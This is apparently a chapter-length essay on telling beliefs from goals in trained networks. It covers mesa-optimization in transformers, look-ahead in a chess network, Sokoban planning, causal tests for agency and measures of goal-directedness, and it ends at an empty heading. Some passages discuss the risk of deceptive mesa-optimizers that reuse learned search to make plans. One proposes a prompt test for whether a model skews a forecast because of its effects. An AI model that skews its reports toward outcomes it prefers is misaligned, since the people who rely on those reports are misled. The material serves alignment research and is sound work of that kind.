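In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied when training leads a network to one-step gradient descent. They used a single linear attention layer and noiseless sequences in which the hidden matrix acts on each coordinate separately without changing that coordinate's size. They also assumed that the starting weights had a convenient structure and that training was idealized, with infinitely small steps.

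The algorithm the network learns depends on the first item of each sequence. If that item's coordinates are independent random numbers with the same distribution, a mean of zero, and few enough extreme values that certain averages stay finite, training converges to a network that takes exactly one gradient step on the internal loss, starting from zero. If every sequence instead starts with a vector of ones, the network does not learn this algorithm. Simulations suggest that it learns a rescaled version, but Zheng and colleagues have not proved this.

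Even a network that learns the algorithm may predict badly. If the first item follows a normal distribution, the network's prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. On long sequences, a single step yields the correct answer multiplied by the step size and by the square of the coordinate's starting value. The network has one step size for all sequences, and those with large starting values influence it most because they produce the largest errors. For a standard normal distribution, the step size is 1/5 and the average squared starting value is 1, which gives the factor of one fifth. The problem disappears if the first item always has a single nonzero coordinate equal to c or −c, because the same step size then works for every sequence.

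In the normal case, the network uses a sound criterion to move toward the best explanation but stops much too early. A poor answer can therefore come from a weak search as well as from a bad criterion, which matters for anyone trying to infer a network's objective from its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues point out that more layers can address the weakness, since von Oswald's deeper networks took several steps and learned harder data.

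### Doubts about language models

It is much less clear that large language models work this way when they learn from examples in a prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the earlier experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability as a by-product of predicting text. The sequence experiments partly address this objection, because their networks were trained only to predict the next item. But von Oswald and colleagues concede that their sequences are far from language, since the sequences consist of continuous quantities and lack language's deep hierarchical structure.

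A forum writer called Blaine was at first excited that "finally the mesa-optimizer people have something to poke at", but went on to write a post titled *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*. Blaine argues that a demonstration in small purpose-built networks doesn't show that GPT learns from its prompt by the same method.

A rival account, which involves no fitting, is that the network uses an induction head, a circuit that finds the earlier item most similar to the current one and predicts whatever came after it. In the series 1, 2, 4, the closest match to the final 4 is 2, and 4 came after 2, so the prediction is 4. One gradient step of size 0.1 gave the same prediction, so the answer alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

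Von Oswald and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of search by making the vectors longer. Finding a close match gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows, while fitting a matrix gets only slightly harder if the sequence grows in proportion. In their trained networks, replacing softmax attention with linear attention in any layer after the first made little difference for long vectors. That fits the gradient account, because an induction head needs softmax to pick out a single match. But text is full of exact repetitions, so matching could well be more useful in text than in sequences of random vectors.

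Von Oswald and colleagues also turned the finding into a design, the "mesa-layer", which solves the fitting problem exactly instead of approaching the answer over many layers. A two-layer network with a mesa-layer outperformed every other model they tested, including seven-layer standard transformers. MesaNet, a 2025 follow-up by several of the same researchers, used the layer in language models with nearly a billion weights. MesaNet provides little evidence about what ordinary language models learn, because people wrote the internal loss into its architecture. But it makes the classification problem less hypothetical, since a language model can now contain an objective over hypotheses whose exact formula is known.

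### The argument over what the finding shows

The dispute about what to call these networks began with an earlier paper by von Oswald and colleagues, who had found the same one-step algorithm in transformers trained directly on regression problems. LawrenceC summarized the paper in the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. In the comments, davidad worried that readers would miss the main point, "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". LawrenceC agreed that calling the network a mesa-optimizer fits the 2019 definition, because the network runs gradient descent, an optimization algorithm, to reduce a particular loss.

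Another commenter, nostalgebraist, denied that the network meets the definition's requirement to represent the objective explicitly. Some programs can compute the derivative of any function they are given, while others compute one fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of something. The transformers are the second kind, because nobody can give them a different loss.

Suppose we wanted to fit 1, 2, 4 by reducing the sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones. The slope at Φ = 0 would then be −(1 + 2) = −3, and a step of 0.1 would give Φ = 0.3. The attention layer described above can't take that step, because it multiplies each item by its successor, which is correct only for squared errors. As nostalgebraist notes, one could probably build a similar layer for absolute errors, but it would contain another fixed formula. And if a fixed formula is enough to make something an optimizer,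 every program is an optimizer of something, like the bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In effect, nostalgebraist is using the paper's own argument against a generous reading of its definition.

The worked example supports nostalgebraist on one point. The layer got from 1, 2, 4 to its prediction without comparing two candidates or computing the loss at Φ = 0 or Φ = 1. Those losses, 10 and 2.5, appear only in an outsider's analysis of the layer. But ordinary gradient descent also needs only the slope of a loss, not its value, and the 2019 paper counts it as an optimizer. Ordinary training differs in that an engineer can swap in a different loss and run the same procedure again.

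LawrenceC came to think it made a lot of sense to define an optimizer as a search process that can be retargeted, and edited the post accordingly, but remained confused about the details. A circuit might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or no prompt might switch it but changing one parameter inside the network would. How much of a circuit can someone change before it counts as a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target? LawrenceC suspected that there is no sharp cutoff, as with "agent" and other terms in the field. The separator in von Oswald's labelling task is a mild example of outside influence. It improved the pairs that the network fitted, but there is no sign that it changed the squared error used to fit them.

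A third, familiar position in the thread is that only objectives about consequences are worrying. The network does optimize something, but its objective is how well a rule fits numbers already in the sequence. One participant who regarded the networks as genuine mesa-optimizers accepted this. Some people had doubted that deceptive systems would arise because they thought training would not find an internal optimization algorithm efficient enough to be worth learning. The participant concluded that the finding undercuts this argument but not another one, that training may favour purely epistemic objectives over objectives about consequences.

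This narrower lesson seems right, and it shows that retargetability and goals are partly separate. A fully retargetable routine for fitting models would still rank explanations, and a fixed controller such as a thermostat still steers the temperature. But retargetability does bear on Hubinger's concern that a system could reuse search machinery from prediction to make plans. If nostalgebraist is right about these transformers, they contain very little to reuse, because a formula for fitting squared errors is no use for choosing between plans. A network with a general search routine that accepted any score would be more worrying, even if it had only ever applied that routine to hypotheses.

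### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

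Such a network might rely entirely on rules of thumb about the current position. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. The knight move makes sense only because White can then give checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

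Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter what it has computed about one square. Jenner and colleagues first made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, choosing changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they ran Leela on the original position while copying in the activations of a single square, in a single layer, from the changed position. If the copied activations ruin the answer, they must have replaced information that Leela needed.

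The square where the third move lands (h4 in the example, counting Black's reply as the second move) is unusually important. On average, patching it in layer 10 lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to about 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, lowered it to about 37%. In the example, the important information is on the changed square in early layers, on h4 in middle layers and on g6 in late layers. It seems to travel backward from the future move to the present one.

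Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When they set the strength of that one connection to zero, the odds of the correct move fell by a factor of at least four and a half in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

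Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 do this for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the researchers blocked information from leaving h4 through the rook heads, the network could still represent a rook arriving there but not what the rook would do next. Interventions of this kind had a similarly large effect in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

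This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one, but it isn't quite evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues say they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions. That brings the network closer to the 2019 definition. But nobody has yet found a number in the network that represents how good a line is, so the objective is easier to infer from Leela's training than to locate inside the network.

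### When look-ahead loses to habit

Leela does not always play the best line it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

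To check whether failed look-ahead explained the errors, the researchers repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. Future moves were still present in the activations and still influenced the probability of the correct move. The network had computed the solution but played a different move, usually a quiet one instead of a sacrifice.

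Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, because later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously got right, so the caution is sometimes useful.

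Sandmann and colleagues explain the caution as a habit that works in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it fails. This is a more modest explanation than a second goal that competes with winning. They reran the tree search that supplies Leela's training targets, and on the forgotten puzzles it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Training would therefore have pushed Leela toward the sacrifice if such positions had come up, but they most likely never did.

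Leela also has a second output, which estimates the probability of winning from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The network's choice of move can therefore conflict with its estimate of the outcome, even though both use the same internal layers. Anyone who had located the look-ahead and assumed that Leela would play the move it favored would have been wrong thousands of times. Similarly, finding a fitting algorithm in the middle layers of the sequence networks would not by itself prove that the output follows it, but the close match between the algorithm's errors and the network's is additional evidence that it does.

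### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in planning procedure. They trained probes to read from its activations, square by square, where the player would later walk and in which direction it would push the boxes. When they altered the activations to represent a different route, the player tended to follow it.

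Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed a similar network in more detail. The network stores planned pushes in groups of activations, each group corresponding to one direction. Its connections extend a path forward from a box and backward from a target until the two meet. When paths compete, the one with stronger activations tends to win, and an obstacle weakens the activations for a path that leads into it. This looks more like comparing plans than anything yet found in Leela, because an activation's strength works somewhat like a score for its path.

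### The two searches compared

| | Number sequences | Chess and Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| What the network searches | Rules that could have produced the sequence | Moves and routes it could take |
| What the score depends on | Items the network has already read | Where the moves would lead |
| What happens to the winner | It yields a prediction of the next item | The player carries it out, unless something overrides it |
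| What a surprise changes | The rule | The position, and so the next move |

To illustrate the last row, suppose the series 1, 2, 4 continues with 7 instead of 8. The best-fitting Φ falls from 2 to 38/21, or about 1.81. The network responds to a failed prediction only by changing its account of the series, and its score doesn't favour making the next item an 8. When an opponent plays an unexpected reply, the chess network receives the new position and proposes a move for it, still ranking moves by whether they lead to a win.

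The game networks need beliefs too. To evaluate the knight sacrifice, Leela has to represent Black's capture, which it can predict but not choose. A world-directed search therefore usually involves forming some beliefs, while the sequence network works without any search over actions.

Leela is also a less clear case of a world-directed system than it first appears. It was trained to match the distribution of moves that a tree search settled on. In this sense it is a predictor of a strong player's choices, and it looks ahead because that is a good way to predict them. It resembles the workshop network that searches for the quickest order of repairs in order to estimate how long the job will take, but the chess engine plays the moves its network favours. The Sokoban networks don't have this ambiguity, since their training rewarded them for getting boxes onto targets. Judging by the loss alone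 can therefore mislead, because a network trained only to predict can learn to search over actions if the data it predicts are somebody's decisions.

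## What separates a belief from a goal

When a prediction failed, the sequence networks changed their rule, while the chess network chose a new move. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used a similar contrast to separate thinking about what is the case from thinking about what to do. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But as Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, if a list includes bread and the basket has none, the detective corrects the mismatch by changing the list, while the shopper changes the contents of the basket.

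Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a goal is a reason to change the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups believing with suspecting and expecting, and groups desiring with wishing and hoping. Someone can have both kinds of attitude toward the same event, such as expecting and hoping that a picnic will be sunny. If it rains, the expectation was mistaken, but the hope was only disappointed.

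Philosophers disagree about what gives a mental state its direction of fit. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts two answers. Michael Smith explains it by the state's tendencies. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist. Others, such as Tenenbaum, appeal to the different aims appropriate to theoretical and practical reasoning. Sobel and Copp (2001) argue against the whole approach in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*.

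It is easy to find problems with Smith's version. A stubborn technician may go on believing that the fuse has blown after a test shows it hasn't, and a football fan may stop wanting a win once the match is lost. Still, tendencies are easier to test in a network than appropriate aims are. The score in the workshop's diagnosis network behaves as Smith's account requires of a belief, since the probability of a blown fuse fell from 0.5 to 0.28 when the operator said that the machine had slowed.

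### Goals in the form of probabilities

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents goals, like beliefs, as probabilities rather than utilities. Mathematical form therefore doesn't distinguish the two in this theory. A goal is a probability distribution g over the observations that an agent would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), and the agent favours plans whose results would, on average, be unsurprising if g were a forecast.

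Suppose that g(warm) = 0.9 and g(cold) = 0.1 for the temperature of a room. If a plan makes the room warm with probability f, its expected surprise in natural logarithms is

−f ln 0.9 − (1 − f) ln 0.1

With the heater on, warmth is 80% likely and the expected surprise is about 0.54. With the heater off, warmth is 30% likely and the expected surprise is about 1.64. The agent therefore turns on the heater. Levine points out that log g plays the role of a utility here, and that any bounded utility over observations has this form, up to an added constant. In this example, warmth is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than cold. (The full score in active inference also subtracts the information that a plan is expected to bring. If the reading reveals the room's state exactly, the two scores become 0.04 and 1.03, and the heater still wins.)

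The same g can also be read as a forecast. If the 0.9 came from nine warm days out of ten, another cold day would lower it to 9/11, or about 0.82, and nobody would adjust the heater. The forecaster's average loss has the same formula as the agent's expected surprise, so with warmth on 30% of days it is also 1.64. The forecaster reduces it to 0.61 by changing g to 0.3, while the agent keeps g and changes f from 30% to 80%. You can't tell from the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 whether g or f will change.

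A system could also use the workshop posterior of 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22 as its g. It would then prefer a failed motor to a blown fuse or a faulty sensor, and might wear out motors as a result. The diagnosis network computes the same three numbers to describe a breakdown that has already happened.

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo sees an advantage in giving goals and world-models the same format. If both describe ways the world could be, one can speak of the distance between a belief and a goal, and of moving toward the goal. Ngo thinks utility functions are global but shallow, because they assign a number to every possible state, usually based on simple features, while goal-models are local but deep. For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together but be unable to say how much worse a particular flawed cathedral would be.

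Ngo would probably find the heater's g too thin to count as a full goal-model. Defining a world-model by the observations it generates seems to Ngo like defining a parliament by the laws it produces, which leaves out the interesting part. But if the general idea is right, failing to find a table of utilities inside a network is poor evidence that the network has no goals.

Better evidence would be whether the network needs a model of a desired state as well as a model of the current one. The wiki entry *goal directedness* describes agents that represent both states, compare them, and plan a route from the current state to the desired one. To explain the diagnosis network's answers, we have to suppose that it represents the machine as it is, but not that it also represents the machine as it should be.

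### What a doubled weight means

Preferences can also distort probabilities. *separating prediction from goal seeking* suggests that people avoid thinking through a future that looks bad by rating it as improbable, which leaves them unprepared if it happens. The mathematical counterpart is the classifier mentioned earlier that gives one class double weight. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the nonprofit LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains why they see a preference in that classifier.

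Fornasiere and colleagues hold that goal-directedness requires a choice between a goal and plausible alternatives to it. A chess engine is built to win, for example, but someone could have built one to lose. They regard the ordinary training loss as a natural consequence of making observations, which involves no such choice. Doubling the weight of one class, by contrast, breaks the symmetry between the classes.

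To see what the weight does, suppose that a network reports a probability q that the motor has failed, and that the correct probability, given the evidence, is p. If training multiplies the loss on motor cases by w, the expected loss is

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1, the best report is the truth, q = p. With p = 0.2 and w = 2, the best report is q = 0.4/1.2 = 1/3.

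An honest reporter could give the same answer. The formula multiplies the odds of a motor failure by w, so here it turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 1 to 2. Bayes's rule also multiplies odds. Suppose the prior odds of a motor failure are 1 to 8, and the operator's remark is twice as likely if the motor has failed. The posterior odds are 2 to 8, a probability of 0.2. A reporter who started from prior odds of 2 to 8 would honestly arrive at odds of 4 to 8, a probability of 1/3. The two reporters would agree after every possible remark, because it makes no difference whether the doubling comes before or after the evidence.

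The doubled weight might even correct an error. Suppose a flood destroyed half of the workshop's motor records and no others. Among cases like this one, there were two motor failures for every four other faults before the flood, but the surviving records contain only one for every four. Training on the surviving records with double weight on motor failures would then produce the right answer, 1/3. If there had been no flood and the records had looked the same from the start, the same training would have produced the same network, but its answer would have been wrong. So Fornasiere and colleagues seem right only if the weight is artificial, as they specify. Examining the network and its loss function would not reveal whether it is.

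Further cases can help distinguish a belief from a preference if the reporter keeps learning. Suppose the honest reporter's 1/3 rests on 10 motor failures in 30 similar cases. After 1,000 more cases with 200 motor failures, the estimate falls to 210/1,030, or 0.204. A network retrained on the new cases with double weight on motor failures would still report about 1/3. This is Smith's test again, since the preference persists through evidence that changes the belief. But a reporter who was extremely confident in the wrong prior would also barely change their estimate, so persistence is evidence of a preference, not proof.

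### Why behaviour is not enough

The doubled weight is a small instance of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer can infer people's preferences from their behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π = p(R). The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, for every situation.

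Even then, R could be any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and always outputs π. Suppose a technician always tries the fuse first. The technician may plan sensibly and want the machine to run, or may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. The technician may also value replacing fuses for its own sake, or hate replacing them and always pick the worst option. All of these descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the technician for longer doesn't help to distinguish them.

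Preferring the simplest description does not settle what the technician wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The fixed routine and the love of replacing fuses are among the simplest descriptions, because each takes only a few extra lines once the program contains the policy. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds little code. A technician who wants the machine to run and acts rationally is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants it broken and always does what least serves that goal.

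A realistic description of a person would probably take a longer program, since it has to record details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and call it a conjecture. The simplicity results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody knows how to define. But the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on either point. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's wants must share assumptions they did not get from observation.

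The ambiguity directly affects beliefs in the workshop example. Suppose the price of a new motor rises until the technician refuses to fit one at 50. The technician may think the old motor has failed with probability 0.5 and value a running machine at 100. A probability of 0.25 and a value of 200 would explain the refusal equally well, because only their product matters.

An observer who knew the value could work out the belief. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalizes this inference. An observer who knows an agent's utility can recover the agent's causal model of whatever affects that utility by changing the environment in many ways and noting where the agent switches from one action to another. The recovered model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and approximate if its choices are close to optimal. The theorem does not specify how the agent represents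 the model internally.

The same holds for the reported probability of 1/3. Someone who knows that w = 2 can infer a belief of 0.2 from it, and someone who knows that w = 1 can infer a belief of 1/3. They have to learn w from something other than the answers.

### What if the outputs had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. An agent acts as it does because of the results it expects, so it would have acted differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be ideal for blocking the flow, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

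Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, moves that way 75% of the time and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, then lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. If the mouse was choosing right to get the cheese, it will start to choose left. It will also switch if the experimenter keeps the original ice and moves the cheese to the left.

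Kenton and colleagues use two further changes to find out what the mouse wants. First, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wanted cheese then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was just a means of getting cheese. Second, the experimenter removes every effect of the mouse's choice. If the choice still varies with the location of the cheese, it does so for some reason other than getting the cheese.

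A useful test for a belief is to change what the system's answers bring about. A pure belief should follow the evidence regardless of its effects, as a weathervane turns with the wind even if its turning affects nothing. If the answers respond to the evidence in the same way whatever they bring about, the evidence is enough to explain them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are utilities. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always respond optimally to each change and that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes. Neither assumption will hold exactly for real networks.

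A thermostat alone fails the test, because if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat a network trained by rewards the same way. After training, the network generally doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different network. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

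This helps with the doubled weight, because we can't tell from the network's answers how the weight came about. Someone chose the number 2, and we can ask what would have led them to choose a different number.

| Why motor cases have double weight | What would have changed the weight | What the weight expresses |
|---|---|---|
| A flood destroyed half of the motor records | Recovering the records | A belief about how often motors fail |
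| Overlooking a motor failure does twice as much damage | A cheap way to limit the damage | A preference about what happens in the workshop |
| Somebody made a typing error | Proofreading | Neither |

Only the weight in the second row depends on what the answers lead to. By the causal test, the second workshop's designers and network together have a goal that the network's answers serve, which is to avoid damage. If the doubled probability were itself a desire, one would expect the goal to be making motors fail. Fornasiere and colleagues' claim is easiest to accept when "preference" means caring more about one kind of error.

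### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test is often impractical because it requires changing what a system's outputs do and letting the system adapt. Some researchers instead try to measure goal-directedness from ordinary behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues published one such measure in 2024. On this measure, a decision is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that it can be predicted well by assuming it optimizes that function. Random choices get the lowest score, and choices that are always uniquely optimal get the highest.

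A mouse that never reaches the cheese may not want it, or may be bad at navigating. To separate these possibilities in language models, Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, 2025). They infer these abilities from the model's performance on subtasks, then test whether it applies them to a larger task. For example, a model that can take careful measurements might take only one when the task calls for many. They found that goal-directedness differs from task performance and is fairly consistent across tasks.

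Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. They first give awkward cases for MacDermott's definition. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching well. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice again counts as optimal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting something depends on how one draws the model. They allow that Everitt's method might handle such cases better.

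Their objection about how finely goals are specified is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, one could say that the diagnosis network aims to name the true fault, the fault that mechanics will write down, or whatever produces a low loss. These descriptions differ only in cases where the mechanics are wrong, and the training records don't identify those cases.

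Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly and that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

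The conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Anyone could tell the two groups apart by giving the networks a few test points and looking at their answers, so there was a fact about which task each had learned, but raw weights were a poor place to look for it. Work on larger networks usually examines activations instead, and in the chess network, changing the activations for a single square often spoiled its choice of move.

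Rajcic and Søgaard think the measures have some use. They take a score to describe how well a formal model fits a system, and would like researchers to study goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents. This position is compatible with the causal test, which also gives answers relative to a model. Such answers can still be informative, because whether the mouse turns left after somebody changes the ice doesn't depend on who is watching.

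### Looking for beliefs behind the mistakes

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze, and it chose one step at a time toward a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open to densely walled. The behavioural tests compared the model's steps with the best possible ones.

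The proportion of optimal steps fell from 97% on the smallest mazes to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and then reached the goal. We would expect this of a system that was trying to reach the goal.

The model did worse when the researchers removed the door and left the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its non-optimal steps were toward the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% when there was no key.

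Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal. The association could be a belief, in that the model might have wrongly expected to need the key, or a goal, in that it might have been drawn to keys whether or not they were useful. The behaviour fits both, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. One could try to separate the two by stating in the prompt that the key opens nothing. A mistaken expectation should then disappear, while an attraction to keys should persist.

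In the second half of their study, Arghal and colleagues addressed the same ambiguity for ordinary mistakes. A step in the wrong direction may still be sensible if the model has a wrong idea of the maze. They trained probes to read from the model's activations what it represented at each square. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They located the model's own position and the goal only roughly, but to within two steps on average, even in the largest mazes, and they identified walls less clearly.

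Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best steps on these decoded maps. On average, 58% of the model's wrong steps would have been right if its map had been accurate, with a range of 37% to 88% across mazes. They infer that many failures came from an imprecise map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but 58% is probably too high. There are only four possible steps, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong steps will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. They also report that the model's steps fit the maps better when they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more candidates makes a match easier in any case.

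Arghal and colleagues also found traces of plans. A probe could predict the model's next step 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more steps, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, though the probe got all five steps right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to choosing its next step.

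The causal evidence is weak. The researchers tried activation patching, as in the chess study, using mazes in which they had moved the model or the goal. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the words that described the maze or immediately before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the maps, had no effect. The model may therefore contain the maps without being guided by them. The study also had to assume that the model's goal was the one in the prompt to separate beliefs from goals, just as Richens and Everitt have to assume a known utility.

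### The causal test applied to a ranking of faults

Suppose a mechanic repairs whichever fault the diagnosis network names, while training still compares the network's answers with the faults that mechanics eventually find and record. To apply the causal test, somebody swaps the repair codes, so that the mechanic fits a new fuse when the network answers "motor" and a new motor when it answers "fuse". A system that was trying to get machines running would learn to answer "fuse" when the motor had failed.

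The diagnosis network would still answer "motor". With fixed weights, it can't respond to the change. Retraining wouldn't change its answers either, provided the repairs don't affect later records, because the mechanics would still record a failed motor. By this test, neither the network nor its training process is trying to influence whether machines run. A learned bonus for short explanations doesn't change this, because it makes some answers wrong but doesn't make any answer depend on what the mechanic does next.

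If the records instead listed the answer after which each machine had started, retraining the network after the codes changed would teach it to answer "fuse" for a failed motor. Its answers would now depend on what they cause, even though its architecture and loss formula might be the same as before and it might have given nearly the same answers with the original codes.

Kenton and colleagues' full procedure does find one goal in the original system. If the scoring rule changes, for example by doubling the weight on motors, retraining changes the answers. If the answers had no effect on the score, changing the rule would not change them. The procedure therefore classifies the answer as a decision and the training score as its utility. Kenton and colleagues treat an example from reinforcement learning the same way. In that example, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring,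 and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic counts as an agent whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

Whether accuracy is a goal in a worrying sense depends on how the system can increase it. In the workshop as described, the system can raise its score only by giving a better answer about a fault that already exists. The score then works as a standard for beliefs, and calling it a goal adds little. This would no longer hold if an answer could affect the fault that the mechanics later record.

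The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues warn that an analyst who looks only at the critic may conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward, although the actor and critic together clearly are. The same is true of the diagnosis network and a technician who uses it. If the codes get mixed up, the technician will soon notice that the repairs have stopped working and find another way to order the right parts. The pair adapts to keep machines running, even though the network's ranking stays the same.

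An experimenter can run a version of this test on a large language model without retraining it, by describing the change in the prompt. For example, the experimenter could ask twice for the probability of a motor failure, giving the same evidence both times but adding in one prompt that an answer above 0.4 will shut down the factory. If the model's only aim is accuracy, the two answers should match. A difference would suggest that the model was considering the effect of its answer, though the experimenter would have to check that it hadn't treated the remark about the factory as evidence about the motor.

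## When a prediction changes what it predicts

The diagnosis network can raise its score only by naming the right fault, because the machine has already stopped when the network answers. A forecast, however, can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the workshop asks a similar network how likely it is that the local supplier will run out of motors next month, and the supplier posts the answer for all its customers to read. A high probability makes other workshops order early, and their orders help use up the supplier's stock.

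A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the probability of what it predicts. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea for machine learning in 2020, but sociologists had already described a case in finance, where the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. A prediction can also make what it predicts less likely. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, 2025).

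### The forecast with the lowest error

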